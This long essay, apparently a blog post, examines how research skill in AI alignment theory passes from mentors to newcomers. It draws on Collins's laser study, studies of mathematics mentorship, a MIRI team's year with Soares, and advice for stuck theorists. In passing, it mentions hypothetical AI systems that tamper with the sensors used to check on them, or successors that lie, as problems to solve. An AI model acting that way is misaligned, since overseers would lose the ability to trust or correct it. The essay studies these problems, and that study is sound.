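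Checkhov used fine silk thread where the Glasgow group had used steel piano wire, and he greased it with lard or by running it behind his ear. Some people's skin was much better for this than others'. He also spent half as long pumping the air out before each trial run, so he could do more runs. But the Glasgow physicists thought they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a value if it came up several times in a morning, while Checkhov would make tiny adjustments for days before he believed one.

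Collins lists five kinds of knowledge that scientists can pass on through this kind of contact: details they hid or had no space to print; details they didn't realise a visitor needed to hear; things that have to be shown, such as how much grease is enough; things that matter without either person noticing; and abilities that nobody can explain, such as speaking one's native language grammatically. Collins saw none of the last kind pass between Moscow and Glasgow. Much of what the Glasgow group learned could therefore have gone into a paper, if anyone had known to include it.

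He suggested that experimenters should report how hard a result was to get, such as that it took 17 months and about 165 attempts. Theorists could easily do the same. A newcomer would learn a lot from reading that a three-page definition of trust was the author's fortieth attempt, and that most of the earlier ones had lasted less than a week. Published theory usually presents only the final definition, so a newcomer may take her tenth failure as a sign that she lacks ability.

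### Students who lost their professors

There is evidence that contact also matters in mathematics, which is closer to alignment theory than lasers and crystals are. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger studied doctoral students of mathematics using the same Nazi dismissals that he later used to study professors. He found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the quality of a department's professors increased a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 percentage points and the chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points.

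Established professors, by contrast, showed no drop in output after losing colleagues. Together, the two results suggest that mathematicians most need good mathematicians around them while they are learning. The results don't show that students benefit by gaining skill, since an eminent professor can also recommend a student to an editor or find her a job. Waldinger also measured the quality of whole departments, not of individual supervisors.

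In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (2020), Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi analyzed data on nearly 40,000 scientists. They compared the students of mentors who later won a major prize with the students of mentors who had similar records at the time but never won. Students of the future winners were two to four times as likely to win prizes or reach similar distinction. They trained before their mentor won, so the prize's prestige had not attracted them, although the more perceptive students may have recognized the exceptional mentors and chosen them.

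The most successful students tended to work on their own topics and to write only a small share of their papers with their mentor. This fits better with mentors passing on something like research taste, which students can use on other problems, than with mentors mainly passing on a topic or co-authorship. It also suggests that a mentored cohort need not become copies of its mentors.

### Learning without a laser to confirm it

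Collins chose his laser partly because anyone could see whether it worked. According to SOCI 325's *Tacit knowledge and experimental reproduction*, course slides on his research, the only way to tell whether knowledge has been transferred is to see whether the recipient's experiment works. That is hard to judge when nobody knows what the experiment should show. In the 1970s, for example, physicists disagreed about whether anyone had detected gravitational waves. If a new detector recorded nothing, either there was nothing to record or its builders had not learned to build a good one. Collins called this problem the experimenter's regress, because researchers need a competent experiment to find the right answer but can't recognise one without already knowing that answer.

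A mentor and a student in alignment theory are usually in this position. If the mentor dislikes the student's definition of trust, the student may not have learned the skill yet, or the mentor's taste may be wrong. Mistakes in measuring sapphire nearly always make Q look too low, so a high value is hard to get by accident, but in alignment theory a mistake can easily make an idea look better than it is. For instance, a vague definition has fewer counterexamples than a precise one.

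Collins accepted that theoretical fields are harder to study in this way, because theorists report learning mainly from publications. He replied that they might not notice what they learn from each other. This is possible but hard to refute. Waldinger's study of mathematics students is better evidence that theorists gain something from contact, though we can't tell exactly what.

### The team that Soares mentored

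The most detailed record of an attempt to pass on skill in alignment theory is *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a written dialogue on LessWrong about a year at MIRI, to which other members of the team added their own accounts. Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa worked there from September 2022, with Nate Soares as a loose mentor. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined from MATS around January, and Jeremy Gillen joined in May.

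The team set out to describe what Soares calls the sharp left turn, the possibility that an AI system's abilities will suddenly carry over to many new situations while the training that made it behave well does not. They later turned to a more general question about how an idealised agent thinks when it pursues a goal. Kwa says they usually examined a problem for a few days to a few months, then dropped it because they decided it was intractable or not what they really wanted.

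Soares talked to the team for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. That is about 20 hours in a five-day week, or a little over three hours a week when averaged over all six. A MATS fellow may get only one hour a week, though she has it to herself. The team's time with Soares was substantial but badly spaced. If they misunderstood him at the end of his week with them, they could spend the next five weeks working on the misunderstanding. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said that this would be harder on him.

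Soares also withheld most of his detailed ideas about how minds work, because he thought they might help people build more capable AI. By Kwa's account, he reasoned that good researchers would manage without these ideas and that the team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk. The team needed his approval to pass on what he did tell them. Because the aim was to absorb his way of thinking, they struggled to tell which of their own ideas came from him, and the arrangement discouraged them from sharing anything. Soares later said he had left such decisions to Hebbar's judgement, and that perhaps the others had never properly understood this.

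### Four accounts of the same year

| Member | Time on the team | View of the output | What he says he gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa | September 2022 to September 2023, quarter-time after March | Underwhelming | Thinking more concretely about cognition |
| Barnett | From September 2022 | Disappointing | Seeing why a proposal would fail on Soares's view |
| Gillen | From May 2023 | A failure, if the aim was to solve any part of alignment | More learning than in any other period of his life |
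| Hebbar | From September 2022 | No verdict | A direction he still found exciting |

Kwa was the most critical. He wanted concrete problems but rarely had any. He also found Soares hard to talk to, because Soares would state a surprising opinion as if it were obvious, or explain it with an unfamiliar analogy. Soares looked distressed when he thought the team had misunderstood something, and Kwa believes the team learned to disagree with Soares less as a result. Kwa kept many of his disagreements to himself.

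That is a serious problem for passing on tacit skill, because a mentor can correct only the mistakes he sees. A student who hides her doubts will keep most of them. Kwa guessed that Soares could have persuaded him on about a third of their disagreements.

Barnett describes similar difficulties and thinks the team often lost several months on work that Soares did not find promising. He remembers the project starting as a study of how various alignment proposals fail, but Soares later seemed to believe that its aim had always been to understand cognition. Barnett suspected that Soares had avoided saying so because he wanted to test the team's research taste, or thought that giving people instructions doesn't work. By around June 2023 the team understood what Soares wanted and was learning specific methods from him, but Barnett thought this had come too late.

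Gillen arrived a month before that. He considers the secrecy rules basically reasonable, though he estimates that communication problems made the project take about twice as long. In the project's last few months, Soares would look at their research, point out where it was going wrong and describe how to spot similar mistakes, which Gillen found extremely valuable. Kwa's complaint about concrete problems puzzled him, since making vague problems concrete was much of what they were there to learn.

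Hebbar says his direction would not have existed without Soares's mentoring. His problem was nowhere near formally defined, but he had a strong sense of what it was about and felt that he, too, had enough to work with. He says a person can have enough intuition to work on such a problem and still be unable to pass that intuition on to anyone else. Soares gives the same explanation for why putting more theorists on a problem doesn't speed up progress.

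After reading some of this, Soares wrote that it left out how the arrangement began. Hebbar had asked him to mentor a group of friends. Soares was happy to fund them but reluctant to give them much attention, and they settled for occasional mentoring, which both sides found unsatisfactory. He also remembered Kwa's side projects differently. Kwa had asked which research he would approve of outside the main direction, then spent months, on and off, on two ideas that Soares turned out not to be excited about. Soares said he had never seen how they would help, but had wanted Kwa to follow his own curiosity and learn from the results.

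Both versions are believable. "Go ahead if you think you'll learn something" is sensible advice for a student, and a student who wants approval will easily hear it as approval. Collins's physicists had the same trouble with the electrodes, when one side gave the other an impression about precision that it may not have intended.

### What the team learned, and what it didn't

The method Soares taught begins with two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and another that it is impossible. The researcher then works through concrete cases and tries to prove theorems until she understands what has gone wrong. Trusting a successor is one such problem. It seems possible because people routinely trust experts who know more than they do, but Löb's theorem seems to rule it out for an agent that relies on proof.

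Kwa says he became much better at working on a conflict once he had one, but never learned to find one. When teammates shared theirs, he found them either silly or incomprehensible. In one team exercise, a driver passes a cliff without swerving. She feels she could have swerved, but if physics determines everything, she couldn't have. Most of the exercise depended on finding this puzzling, but Kwa thought it was just a confusion about the word "could".

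That may be a good answer, but a student who isn't puzzled has no reason to go on to the next step, and telling her she ought to be puzzled won't help. This puzzlement is what Polanyi meant by seeing something hidden, and on Kwa's evidence it is the hardest part of the skill to pass on.

Gillen gives an example of the part that was passed on. He wanted an agent that could improve its picture of the world without changing what its goal meant. He started with an agent whose beliefs formed a network of linked variables. If its goal is to keep a room warm and it learns about molecules, it can replace the part of the network that explains temperature with a more detailed one, and the goal still refers to temperature.

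Barnett then noticed that the agent didn't seem able to plan to gather evidence. In the example, it would have no reason to look at a thermometer. Fixing this required the agent to predict how it would plan after looking, which meant modelling its own future reasoning. Gillen had unintentionally arrived at the problem of how an agent can trust a later version of itself. He gained more respect for existing work on that problem, including logical induction, but no insight that was new to other people.

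Gillen says potential flaws seemed small and easy to fix until he made a tiny version of the problem and tried to fix them there. His small models broke in specific ways, and each time he knew what to change next. This may explain why he learned more from failure than Kwa, who says the team learned very little from abandoning directions as intractable or irrelevant.

Kwa also thought the problems were too hard to practise on. He recommends choosing exercises at which you will succeed at least half the time. If each research direction takes six weeks and has a 5 per cent chance of working out, a team can try about nine in a year. The chance that none works is 0.95⁹, or 63 per cent, and the team would then have no success to compare with its failures. At a 50 per cent success rate, the chance of nine failures is about one in 500.

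### Was it contact, secrecy, inexperience or difficulty?

The team's output was poor, but six newcomers would probably have produced little in a year even with an ideal mentor. Apart from Barnett, who had a master's degree in physics, nobody on the team had more than a year and a half of research experience. Kwa and Gillen both thought more experience would have helped. MIRI's experienced researchers had worked on related questions for years, and the institute's main research effort had already failed.

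Some members of the team learned more than others. The difficulty of the subject and the limits on what Soares would share were much the same for everyone, so neither explains the difference by itself. Timing probably explains some of it. Kwa cut his hours in March, but the team only began to understand what Soares wanted in about June. Gillen was there for most of the good months and few of the frustrating ones. Kwa also says that Gillen and Hebbar had more meetings with Soares than he did. Temperament matters too, since Hebbar was more comfortable with open-ended problems to begin with.

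Secrecy may have done more harm by shutting out other people's input than by stopping Soares's ideas from spreading. Late in the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, who pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had known of them. The main problem was that the team's approach was too similar to what other computer scientists had tried for many easy discoveries to remain. An outsider could have raised this in the first month. Kwa later guessed, very roughly, that Soares's way of thinking had a 15 per cent chance of being useful for building AI and, if it was useful and the team talked freely, up to a 50 per cent chance of spreading. The risk of useful ideas spreading was therefore at most 7.5 per cent, much lower than he had estimated during the project.

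Kwa still doesn't think they should have worked without Soares. The purpose of the project was to learn how Soares thinks, and without him they would have been one more group of junior researchers working on a very hard problem.

The members' reports that they learned to think better deserve some weight, because they considered the project a failure and had little reason to flatter it. What they learned is less clear. Barnett says he can now look at a proposal as Soares would and say why it will break. Soares could confirm that Barnett predicts his judgments, much as a working laser confirmed its builders' skill, but that wouldn't show the judgments are right. Barnett was aware of this, and when he wrote, he was stepping back from the project to work out what he believed himself.

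### Learning by correction

The last few months, as Gillen describes them, are the closest thing here to what Checkhov did in Glasgow. Soares looked at a particular piece of research and said where it had gone wrong. The students saw which of the many points he could have raised mattered to him, and that is hard to learn from an essay on method.

This takes a lot of a mentor's time, and it works only on mistakes the mentor sees. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and has mentored many newcomers, writes in *My Research Process: Understanding and Cultivating Research Taste* (2025) that researchers develop taste in projects more slowly than taste in small decisions, such as which experiment to run next. They find out quickly whether a small decision was good, but it can take months to find out whether a project was. A mentor's opinion can stand in for some of the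 missing results. Nanda suggests that students predict what a mentor will say before asking, because a wrong prediction shows them where their judgement differs from the mentor's.

A student of theory can do this too, but she should ask for the mentor's reasons whenever she is surprised. She may also need a second mentor with different taste, because there are few experiments to check the first mentor's taste against.

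### Learning by exercises

Wentworth tried to turn some of his own habits into exercises that other people could do without him. In the "giant text file", adapted from an exercise Soares recommends, a participant opens a blank document and writes down everything she can think of about one broad subject. Wentworth's subject was what systems produced by a selection process, such as natural selection or the training of a neural network, have in common. She includes hunches, possible experiments and where each idea came from. She works fast and doesn't try to connect any of it to solving alignment. The file gives her material for the later exercises and a record of what she thought before her colleagues influenced her.

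To practise "prototypical examples", a researcher picks a technical paper from an unfamiliar field and reads the abstract one sentence at a time. After each sentence, she sketches a concrete example of what it might mean, without looking anything up, while her partner complains that the example is too vague. For the claim that a successor inherits its designer's guarantees, she might picture a chess program that never makes an illegal move and that writes a better chess program. If the next sentence mentions successors with fewer resources, she has to change the picture. According to *MATS Models*, the physicist Richard Feynman followed mathematicians' explanations this way, and objected when a theorem was false for the example in his head.

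In the "game tree of alignment", a group applies the moves of builder/breaker to the whole subject, listing strategies, how each one fails, how it might be repaired and how the repair fails. On one branch, people might inspect an AI system's successor before approving it, and fail because they don't understand its concepts. On another, they might train the system to explain itself, and fail because they can't tell whether it uses words as they do. The same difficulty appears on both branches, so it is probably worth working on directly. Wentworth thinks most newcomers spend years on unimportant problems because they never follow enough branches to notice such patterns.

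About 15 people wrote out a game tree together as an enormous nested list. Wentworth enjoyed the chaos, but many participants complained that they couldn't manage it. Noticing that two failures are really the same also takes judgement. A beginner might fill 20 pages with failures and see no pattern in them.

The exercises differ in how well they work without Wentworth. In one, pairs estimate how long each part of a program will take to run, then run it to check. In another, they design quick experiments that reveal something general about a system rather than just answer a yes-or-no question. Wentworth says this second exercise relied heavily on his feedback and probably needs more work before others can use it. His written instructions did not give readers the ability to tell a good answer from a bad one, much as the published articles on the laser left out what builders needed to know.

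Wentworth also recommends spending at least a month trying to solve a famous hard problem, such as finding a fast way to factor large integers. Such a problem is much harder than the ones Kwa recommends for practice, which you can solve half the time. But the student can still learn from failing, because she can test whether her method factors large numbers quickly and often see why it doesn't. Wentworth wants her to acquire habits such as guessing roughly what a calculation will give before doing it, and seeking feedback early. The MIRI team's problems were both very hard and very hard to check, which is the worst combination for practice.

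### Learning from abstract advice

In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that mentors give very motivated students advice that is firm but as abstract as possible. He compares this to a climbing coach who might tell a climber to try a greater variety of methods, but doesn't tell her where to put her foot. The mentor only nudges students in roughly the right direction, which leaves them room to find new ways of thinking.

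He adds a test for such advice, taken from Yudkowsky's thought experiment about a telephone to the past that transmits only the kind of reasoning behind what you say. If you told a student to trust a particular expert about a key question, the message would come out as "trust somebody about this question", which is usually bad advice. "Look for the case in which your own proposal fails" would come through unchanged.

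He advises students to play builder/breaker five or ten times as much as they otherwise would, mainly on complete proposals for a safe AI system, because someone who studies only one component can assume that another component handles the hard part. When an idea fails, they should draw the broadest lesson they can and then try to refute it. For example, a student who concludes that a chess program is too simple to teach her about minds should consider whether the same applies to every system that isn't much like a mind. The broad lesson will often be wrong, but it gives her something to test on her next idea. The MIRI team might have learned more from its abandoned directions if it had done this each time.

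Advice this general is easy to misapply. Soares told Kwa to follow his curiosity, advice that would easily survive Yudkowsky's game of telephone, and Kwa spent months on something neither of them believed in. A climber can experiment with methods because she knows when she has fallen, but a theorist may need someone else to tell her that her new definition has failed. Benson-Tilsen recommends his approach only for very motivated students, and he says his own success as a mentor is unknown.

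A mentor could reasonably start with exercises whose results the student can check, then spend most of his time correcting her attempts at a real problem, and become more abstract as she learns to find her own mistakes. Weekly meetings would suit the middle stage better than a full week every month and a half. He should also tell her how many of his own ideas have failed, and how long it took him to notice. The Glasgow physicists kept going through 20 failures because they had seen how much patience a good measurement took, and because they trusted the man who said it was possible. A mentor in alignment theory can't give a student the same assurance, because what she is looking for may not exist.

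## What helps people through months without progress

A theorist who can't be sure that an answer exists also can't easily tell why she hasn't found one. Her problem may be too hard for anyone at present, or it may still be only a feeling that something is confusing. She may lack a skill that other people have, or she may have run out of money or morale. All four can feel the same to her, but they need different remedies. For example, a two-week holiday may help if she is exhausted, but not if she needs to learn more mathematics.

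### Four ways to be stuck

Thomas Kwa, one of the newcomers Soares mentored at MIRI, gives an example of a problem that is too hard. His team wanted an agent that would keep its designers' goal even after it began to examine its own thinking. Such an agent might rewrite all its concepts in a more efficient language, or invent a new branch of moral philosophy that changed its priorities. Kwa told Bird Concept and colleagues that solving the full problem seemed well out of reach for now. Researchers usually solve a simpler version in such cases, but he pointed out that nobody knows which simplifying assumptions to make. Finding out may require theory that doesn't exist yet, or more knowledge of how future AI systems will work. Someone stuck like this can work on part of the problem, or write down what stopped her and return in a few years.

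The same team had begun by trying to characterise Soares's sharp left turn, an idea that was not yet a definite problem. A year later, Kwa no longer considered it a well-defined way for a system to fail. He described it as an observation that abilities sometimes carry over further than alignment does, plus a claim that practical designs will probably meet the conditions for this. The team had thought about those conditions but reached no conclusions he considered groundbreaking. When a problem is still this vague, it is too early to try to prove anything, but it helps to have a collection of examples and somebody who keeps asking what the words mean.

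Jeremy Gillen, who joined later, mainly lacked skill at building toy models that were small enough to work through on paper but still captured the intuition he cared about. He thought it would have helped to know more toy models and to have played with them more, so he listed some kinds of problem to practise on. One is to give a simple agent a goal about something it can't easily observe, without building the right concepts into the agent.

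Wentworth thinks people who see no way into a hard problem are usually missing knowledge. In the discussion of his *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he says people generally find a way in by noticing that the problem resembles something they already know, then borrowing its tools. If he is right, one sign that a stuck researcher lacks the relevant knowledge is that someone with a different background can suggest a next step within an afternoon.

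In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, a researcher explains that he quit for lack of money. Paul Christiano had helped him get nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020. Two funds then rejected his applications, and he knew of no alignment organisation that would employ him remotely. He had settled on $5,000 a month, from which he paid his own social insurance, and he had to take time off to do his accounts.

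Another researcher, replying to Wentworth, had worked on the hard version of the alignment problem several times, alone and unfunded, for months at a stretch, and burned out each time. This person felt that funders had failed them, but also thought that they themselves could have been stronger, or could have lived in Berkeley instead of Philadelphia. It is hard to tell from this account whether the problem was too difficult or the conditions were too bad, because someone who is lonely and worried about rent may give up on a problem they could have solved.

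### How long to persist

Kwa and Gillen disagreed about what a lack of concrete problems meant. Kwa's rule that people should succeed at least half the time is about practice. He is more tentative about abandoning a research problem, saying only that it is "not crazy" to give up and try a different angle. After talking to dozens of people at a machine learning conference, he thought the average author there would drop an opaque problem and find one that would yield a paper. Alignment researchers can't switch as freely, because they need the answer to a particular question. But Kwa took the shortage of concrete problems as a sign that his team was progressing too slowly, either because they were inexperienced or because there was nothing to find.

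Gillen thought the team had come to learn how to make vague problems concrete, so he didn't see a shortage of ready-made concrete problems as a reason to stop. He also worried about getting stuck on an intractable problem forever. He checks whether he is still excited about the research after he has argued with people who disagree, or imagined how it looks to outsiders, and tried to weigh everything together. Soares had recently given the team similar advice, which was to follow whatever source of hope felt most real.

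Gillen's test has the advantage that a theorist can use it before she has any results. But it depends heavily on temperament, and a good debater could go on defending a bad idea for years. A theorist could make the test stricter by writing down, before the argument, which objection would persuade her to stop.

Months without progress should count more heavily against an idea if the researcher expected progress sooner. Suppose she starts out 50 per cent confident that her approach can work. If it can, she expects a 10 per cent chance each month of finding something that shows it, and if it can't, she will never find such a thing. After six months with nothing, her confidence should be about 35 per cent, and after two years about 7 per cent. If she had expected only a 2 per cent chance each month, it should still be about 47 per cent after six months and 38 per cent after two years.

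Six months without progress are therefore strong evidence against a practice exercise and weak evidence against a new theory of trust. But a researcher has to decide at the start how long she expects the work to take. If she decides after a year without progress that she always expected it to take ten, nothing will count against her approach.

Some people think great discoveries justify a very low monthly figure. The commenter aysja, replying to Wentworth, wrote that early work on a new subject requires being willing to stay confused, and that Darwin and Einstein both went years without publishable results on their main questions. Kwa had used history to argue the opposite. John von Neumann worked out by reasoning alone that organisms must pass on hereditary information in digital form so that errors can be corrected, but it took X-ray data to reveal the structure of DNA. Kwa suspected that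 experiments might likewise achieve what theory could not in the study of intelligence.

In the comments on the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, aysja answered that Erwin Schrödinger had predicted in 1944 that the hereditary molecule would be an aperiodic crystal, a stable structure that doesn't simply repeat. This prediction guided the people who found the structure of DNA. Darwin needed more than a year to get from what breeders do to the idea that nature selects without anyone choosing. Kwa partly conceded. He had thought the hard part of special relativity was finding its equations, but Hendrik Lorentz worked on those between 1892 and 1904 without arriving at the theory. Kwa came to think that young sciences gain most from clearing up confusion, while mature ones gain more from experiments.

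These examples show that a long period of confusion can come before a discovery, but not how often it leads to one, because biographers rarely write about people who stayed confused for years and then gave up.

### Do theorists turn away from hard problems?

In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth argues that the field gives up on hard problems far too easily. He compares it to a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Part of his explanation is that this can happen without anyone showing bad judgement. In his example, Alice spends a few months on the problem of getting honest answers from an AI system that knows more than she does. She learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue and a person judges them. He produces a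 few small results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

A field can shift quickly towards easy problems if people working on hard ones give up more often, even if nobody prefers easy problems. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that each year 80 per cent of those on hard problems give up, compared with 20 per cent of those on easy ones. After two years, two people are still working on hard problems and 32 on easy ones.

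Wentworth's other explanation is that people flinch from hard problems. Carol works on the same problem as Alice, and notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. She wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors, but she can't see where to begin, and after a few seconds she goes back to something easier. Afterwards she might say that she is making useful marginal progress, or that near-term AI systems will solve the harder part. He thinks that most often she doesn't ask whether her work helps, because her friends behave as if it does.

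When one reader asked whether people really flinch from the hard problems, another said that people used to admit it openly, explaining that the real problems were too difficult and they needed to eat and have friends. A third had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over about two years and thought few of them were confronting the hard problems. These are impressions, and people who share Wentworth's research taste are more likely to see flinching when someone chooses a different problem.

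A more encouraging reply came from someone who teaches people how to think and sometimes tries to put them in Carol's position. These students are supposed to think aloud, but at this point they go quiet, and the teacher believes the real mental work begins then. If so, Carol's few blank seconds don't show that she lacks ability or that her problem is hopeless. She could decide in advance to stay with the question for an hour before changing it.

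Several replies questioned whether Wentworth knows which problems are the hard ones. One commenter noted that theorists' lists of core problems all differ, and that Christiano had published 27 points of disagreement with Yudkowsky. Most of these theorists must therefore be wrong about something important, and those who refuse to change direction may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach. The commenter guessed that this had been as large a problem for alignment as researchers choosing problems because they are easy to work on. Another thought Alice had given up too soon, because the known objections to her approach apply to the worst case and don't rule out a messy solution that works in practice.

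That second objection is awkward for Wentworth because he presents Alice as the one who judged correctly. From the outside, a person who sees that she has no traction looks like one who has flinched. Asking each of them what she tried and why it failed could tell them apart, since Carol would have much less to say.

Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, since he has tried training newcomers and found no substitute for years of study. He blames the present situation on recruitment from student clubs. Someone replying with MATS's perspective said that only about 20 per cent of its fellows in the last four or so programmes were undergraduates. One reader asked whether anybody had checked that physicists make progress on these problems, or whether they just spend longer on them without getting anywhere. Nobody seems to have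 reported such a test. The argument about Alice and Bob holds either way, because it would apply equally to a field full of physicists if their funders rewarded visible results.

Theorists also have a practical reason to resist the pull of easy work. *Focus on the Hardest Part First* warns that if a project needs both an easy part and a hard part, time spent on the easy one is wasted if the hard one turns out to be impossible. Suppose each part takes six months to try, with a 90 per cent chance of success for the easy part and 10 per cent for the hard part. The project has a 9 per cent chance of success in either order. Starting with the easy part takes 11.4 months on average, because the theorist usually goes on to the hard one. Starting with the hard part takes 6.6 months on average, because it usually fails and she can stop.

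She saves that time only if she knows after six months that the hard part has failed, and with a problem like trust, she may not know. Starting with the easy part also makes sense if it will teach her something about the hard one, as it often does in theoretical work.

### Breaks, small steps and patient money

Taking a break is common advice for people who are stuck, and psychologists have tested it many times. In a typical experiment, volunteers start a puzzle, and some take a break before trying again. In 2009 Ut Na Sio and Thomas Ormerod combined 117 such studies and found an average benefit of about 0.29 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who took a break would do better than one who didn't about 58 per cent of the time.

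In experiments with puzzles, breaks helped more when people had worked longer on the puzzle beforehand, and less when they spent the break on something demanding. The benefit was greatest for tasks that required many different ideas. This suggests that a theorist should work hard on her question before taking a break, then do something easy, such as sorting out her notes. But the breaks in these experiments usually lasted minutes, and the experimenters had chosen the puzzles. The studies don't show that leaving a theory alone for a month will help, or that a break can make up for knowledge she lacks, such as probability theory.

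The best-known advice for maintaining morale is to take small, visible steps. Teresa Amabile and Steven Kramer based it on nearly 12,000 daily diary entries by 238 people in seven companies. People reported progress on 76 per cent of their best-mood days and 25 per cent of their worst-mood days. They reported setbacks on 13 per cent of the best days and 67 per cent of the worst. Even events that mattered little to a project often had a large effect on how people felt about it.

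The diaries don't prove that progress improved anyone's mood, since people in a good mood may also get more done or describe the same day more favourably. The teams also had projects with fairly clear goals, so they could recognise a step forward. An alignment theorist who needs to feel progress every day can easily end up like Bob. She would do better to count ruling out a definition as progress. For example, if she shows that her definition of trust would approve a successor that lies, she has made progress, even though she has one fewer definition. A dated list of rejected definitions would let her see this progress in a bad week. Several people in the discussion of Wentworth's essay wanted researchers to publish such failures too, so that others wouldn't repeat them.

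Funders can make a slow period easier or harder to bear. In 2011 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared 73 biomedical scientists in the United States appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mostly on National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants. They weighted the comparison to make the two groups as similar as possible. HHMI appoints people for five years, lets them change direction and is lenient at the first renewal. NIH grants tend to be shorter, pay for a project described in advance and are harder to renew after a failure.

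An HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output by an estimated 39 per cent and the number of papers among the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. Appointees also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. You would expect this increase in both successes and failures if patient funding encourages people to take risks.

HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and it also gave them more money and prestige, so the result can't be credited to patience alone. The finding still seems relevant to theory, where short grants push people towards quick results. One researcher in the discussion of Wentworth's essay thought that almost all junior researchers have an incentive to churn out papers for longer than they should. This researcher had stopped doing so over the previous six months and was much happier, but would have stopped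 sooner if short grants had not required visible progress.

A funder of alignment theory would have a harder job than HHMI. HHMI could look at published experiments when deciding whose funding to renew, but a theorist might have only a better question after five years. One commenter proposed asking forecasters to predict how much MIRI would like a piece of research in five years, then funding the research with high predicted ratings. This would at least reward something other than immediate output, but it would also reward theorists for sharing MIRI's taste, and MIRI has largely stopped supporting this kind of theory.

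Studies of doctoral students offer some evidence about how long, uncertain projects affect health. Surveys often find high rates of depression, but distressed students may be more likely to answer them. A Swedish team led by Sanna Bergvall avoided this problem by using national health registers. They found that before starting a doctorate, students used psychiatric medication about as often as other people with master's degrees. By the fifth year, their use was about 40 per cent higher than before they started.

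Another team, led by Matti Keloharju, found that about 7 per cent of doctoral students received medication or a diagnosis for depression in a given year, and about 5 per cent for anxiety. These rates were less than a third of those in earlier surveys. The two findings are compatible, since a 40 per cent increase would raise a rate of 5 per cent to only 7. Registers also omit people who suffer without seeing a doctor.

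Neither study separates lack of progress from low pay, bad supervision or worry about jobs. But Swedish doctoral students usually have a salary, a supervisor and an established discipline. An independent alignment theorist may have none of these, so the Swedish figures probably understate her risk.

### What each arrangement can offer

The table applies these distinctions to the four ways of working. Nobody has compared the four directly, so the entries are judgements based on the accounts and studies in this and earlier sections.

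| | Problem too hard | Not yet a problem | Missing skill | Low morale or money | What it may make worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Freedom to drop it | Time to stay confused | Slow self-study | Very little | Burnout, with nobody to notice |
| Pair | A second opinion on stopping | Questions from a facilitator | Whatever the partner knows | Regular company | Carrying on for each other's sake |
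| Retreat | Quick criticism from veterans | Many new examples | People to learn from later | A temporary lift | Pressure to have something to present |
| Cohort | A mentor who knows what has failed | Some help, against a deadline | Teaching and practice | Pay for a fixed term | A drift towards problems that finish on time |

Pairs and small teams have a particular difficulty with quitting. Two theorists may each privately think their project should end but keep quiet out of kindness, because each believes the other still loves it. They may lose a year this way. To avoid this, they could meet every three months and, before talking, separately write down whether they would start the same project today. If both write "no", they discover that they share doubts neither would have volunteered.

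A group can also lose hope together. In a reply to Wentworth, a theorist whom MIRI had once supported wrote that when MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that every similar approach was doomed. MIRI's extreme pessimism also sapped people's motivation. Deference is dangerous here too, because people can adopt others' feelings about their prospects. It may help a demoralised theorist to spend less time with demoralised colleagues, even excellent ones.

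The disagreement about cohorts became specific when a physics doctoral student asked, in a comment on *The Field of AI Alignment*, how to find out whether they had anything to contribute. They had no ideas for alignment research yet, but thought some might come if they worked with someone for a while, and they didn't mind being an underpaid assistant. They feared that MATS would lead them to work on problems that were easy rather than important.

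One person replied that even a useless project at MATS would give the student a chance to argue with others about the field's problems, and could be dropped afterwards. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen strongly disagreed. He thought the programme would use up motivation the student could have spent on real research, and surround them with people who would pull them towards easier work long after it ended. He said that with $30,000 a year, the student could start thinking about alignment from scratch. A defender of MATS answered that mentors and critical peers were extremely valuable to a beginner, but agreed that fellows shouldn't have to write competitive grant applications so early, and wanted some of them to have one or two years of funding to explore.

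Both sides had a point, but neither remedy fits the student's description very well. The student already had the technical training that Wentworth looks for but lacked a question to work on. A year alone might supply one, but the student guessed that ideas would come from working with somebody. The natural first choice is therefore to work in a pair, perhaps with a theorist who needs an assistant, and joining a cohort is a reasonable way to meet such a partner.

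### A theorist six months in

Suppose a theorist has spent six months on the hunch that an agent should trust a successor whose mistakes it could recognise afterwards. She has 40 pages of notes and no result. It makes sense for her to check the four causes in order, starting with the easiest to rule out.

A researcher who has gone months without progress should first ask whether she would want to continue if she were rested and next year's rent were paid. If she can't tell, she should take two weeks off before deciding, because exhaustion will affect her other answers. If the problem is money, she needs a grant, a part-time job or a place in a cohort, and her work on defining trust can wait.

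Next, the researcher should try to write down a claim that could turn out to be false. If she can't do this after a day or two, she doesn't have a research problem yet and should look for a facilitator, because a group of clever critics would probably attack something she didn't mean.

If a researcher who is stuck has a claim, she can send two pages about it to three people with different training and ask what they would try next. If they make a good suggestion that she can't carry out, she probably lacks a skill that a mentor or a cohort could help her learn. If none of them can suggest anything, the problem may be too hard. A few days with experienced theorists would then be worth the cost of travel, because they might find a simpler version that keeps the part she cares about, or a reason why no such version exists. If they find neither, she should write up how far she got and work on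 something else.

In this case, she is sleeping well and has money for four more months. She writes that an agent can safely trust a successor if every mistake leaves evidence that the agent can check within an hour. She soon sees that this is false, because a successor could do unlimited damage in 59 minutes. She adds a limit on the harm one mistake can do, and the claim is now definite enough to show people.

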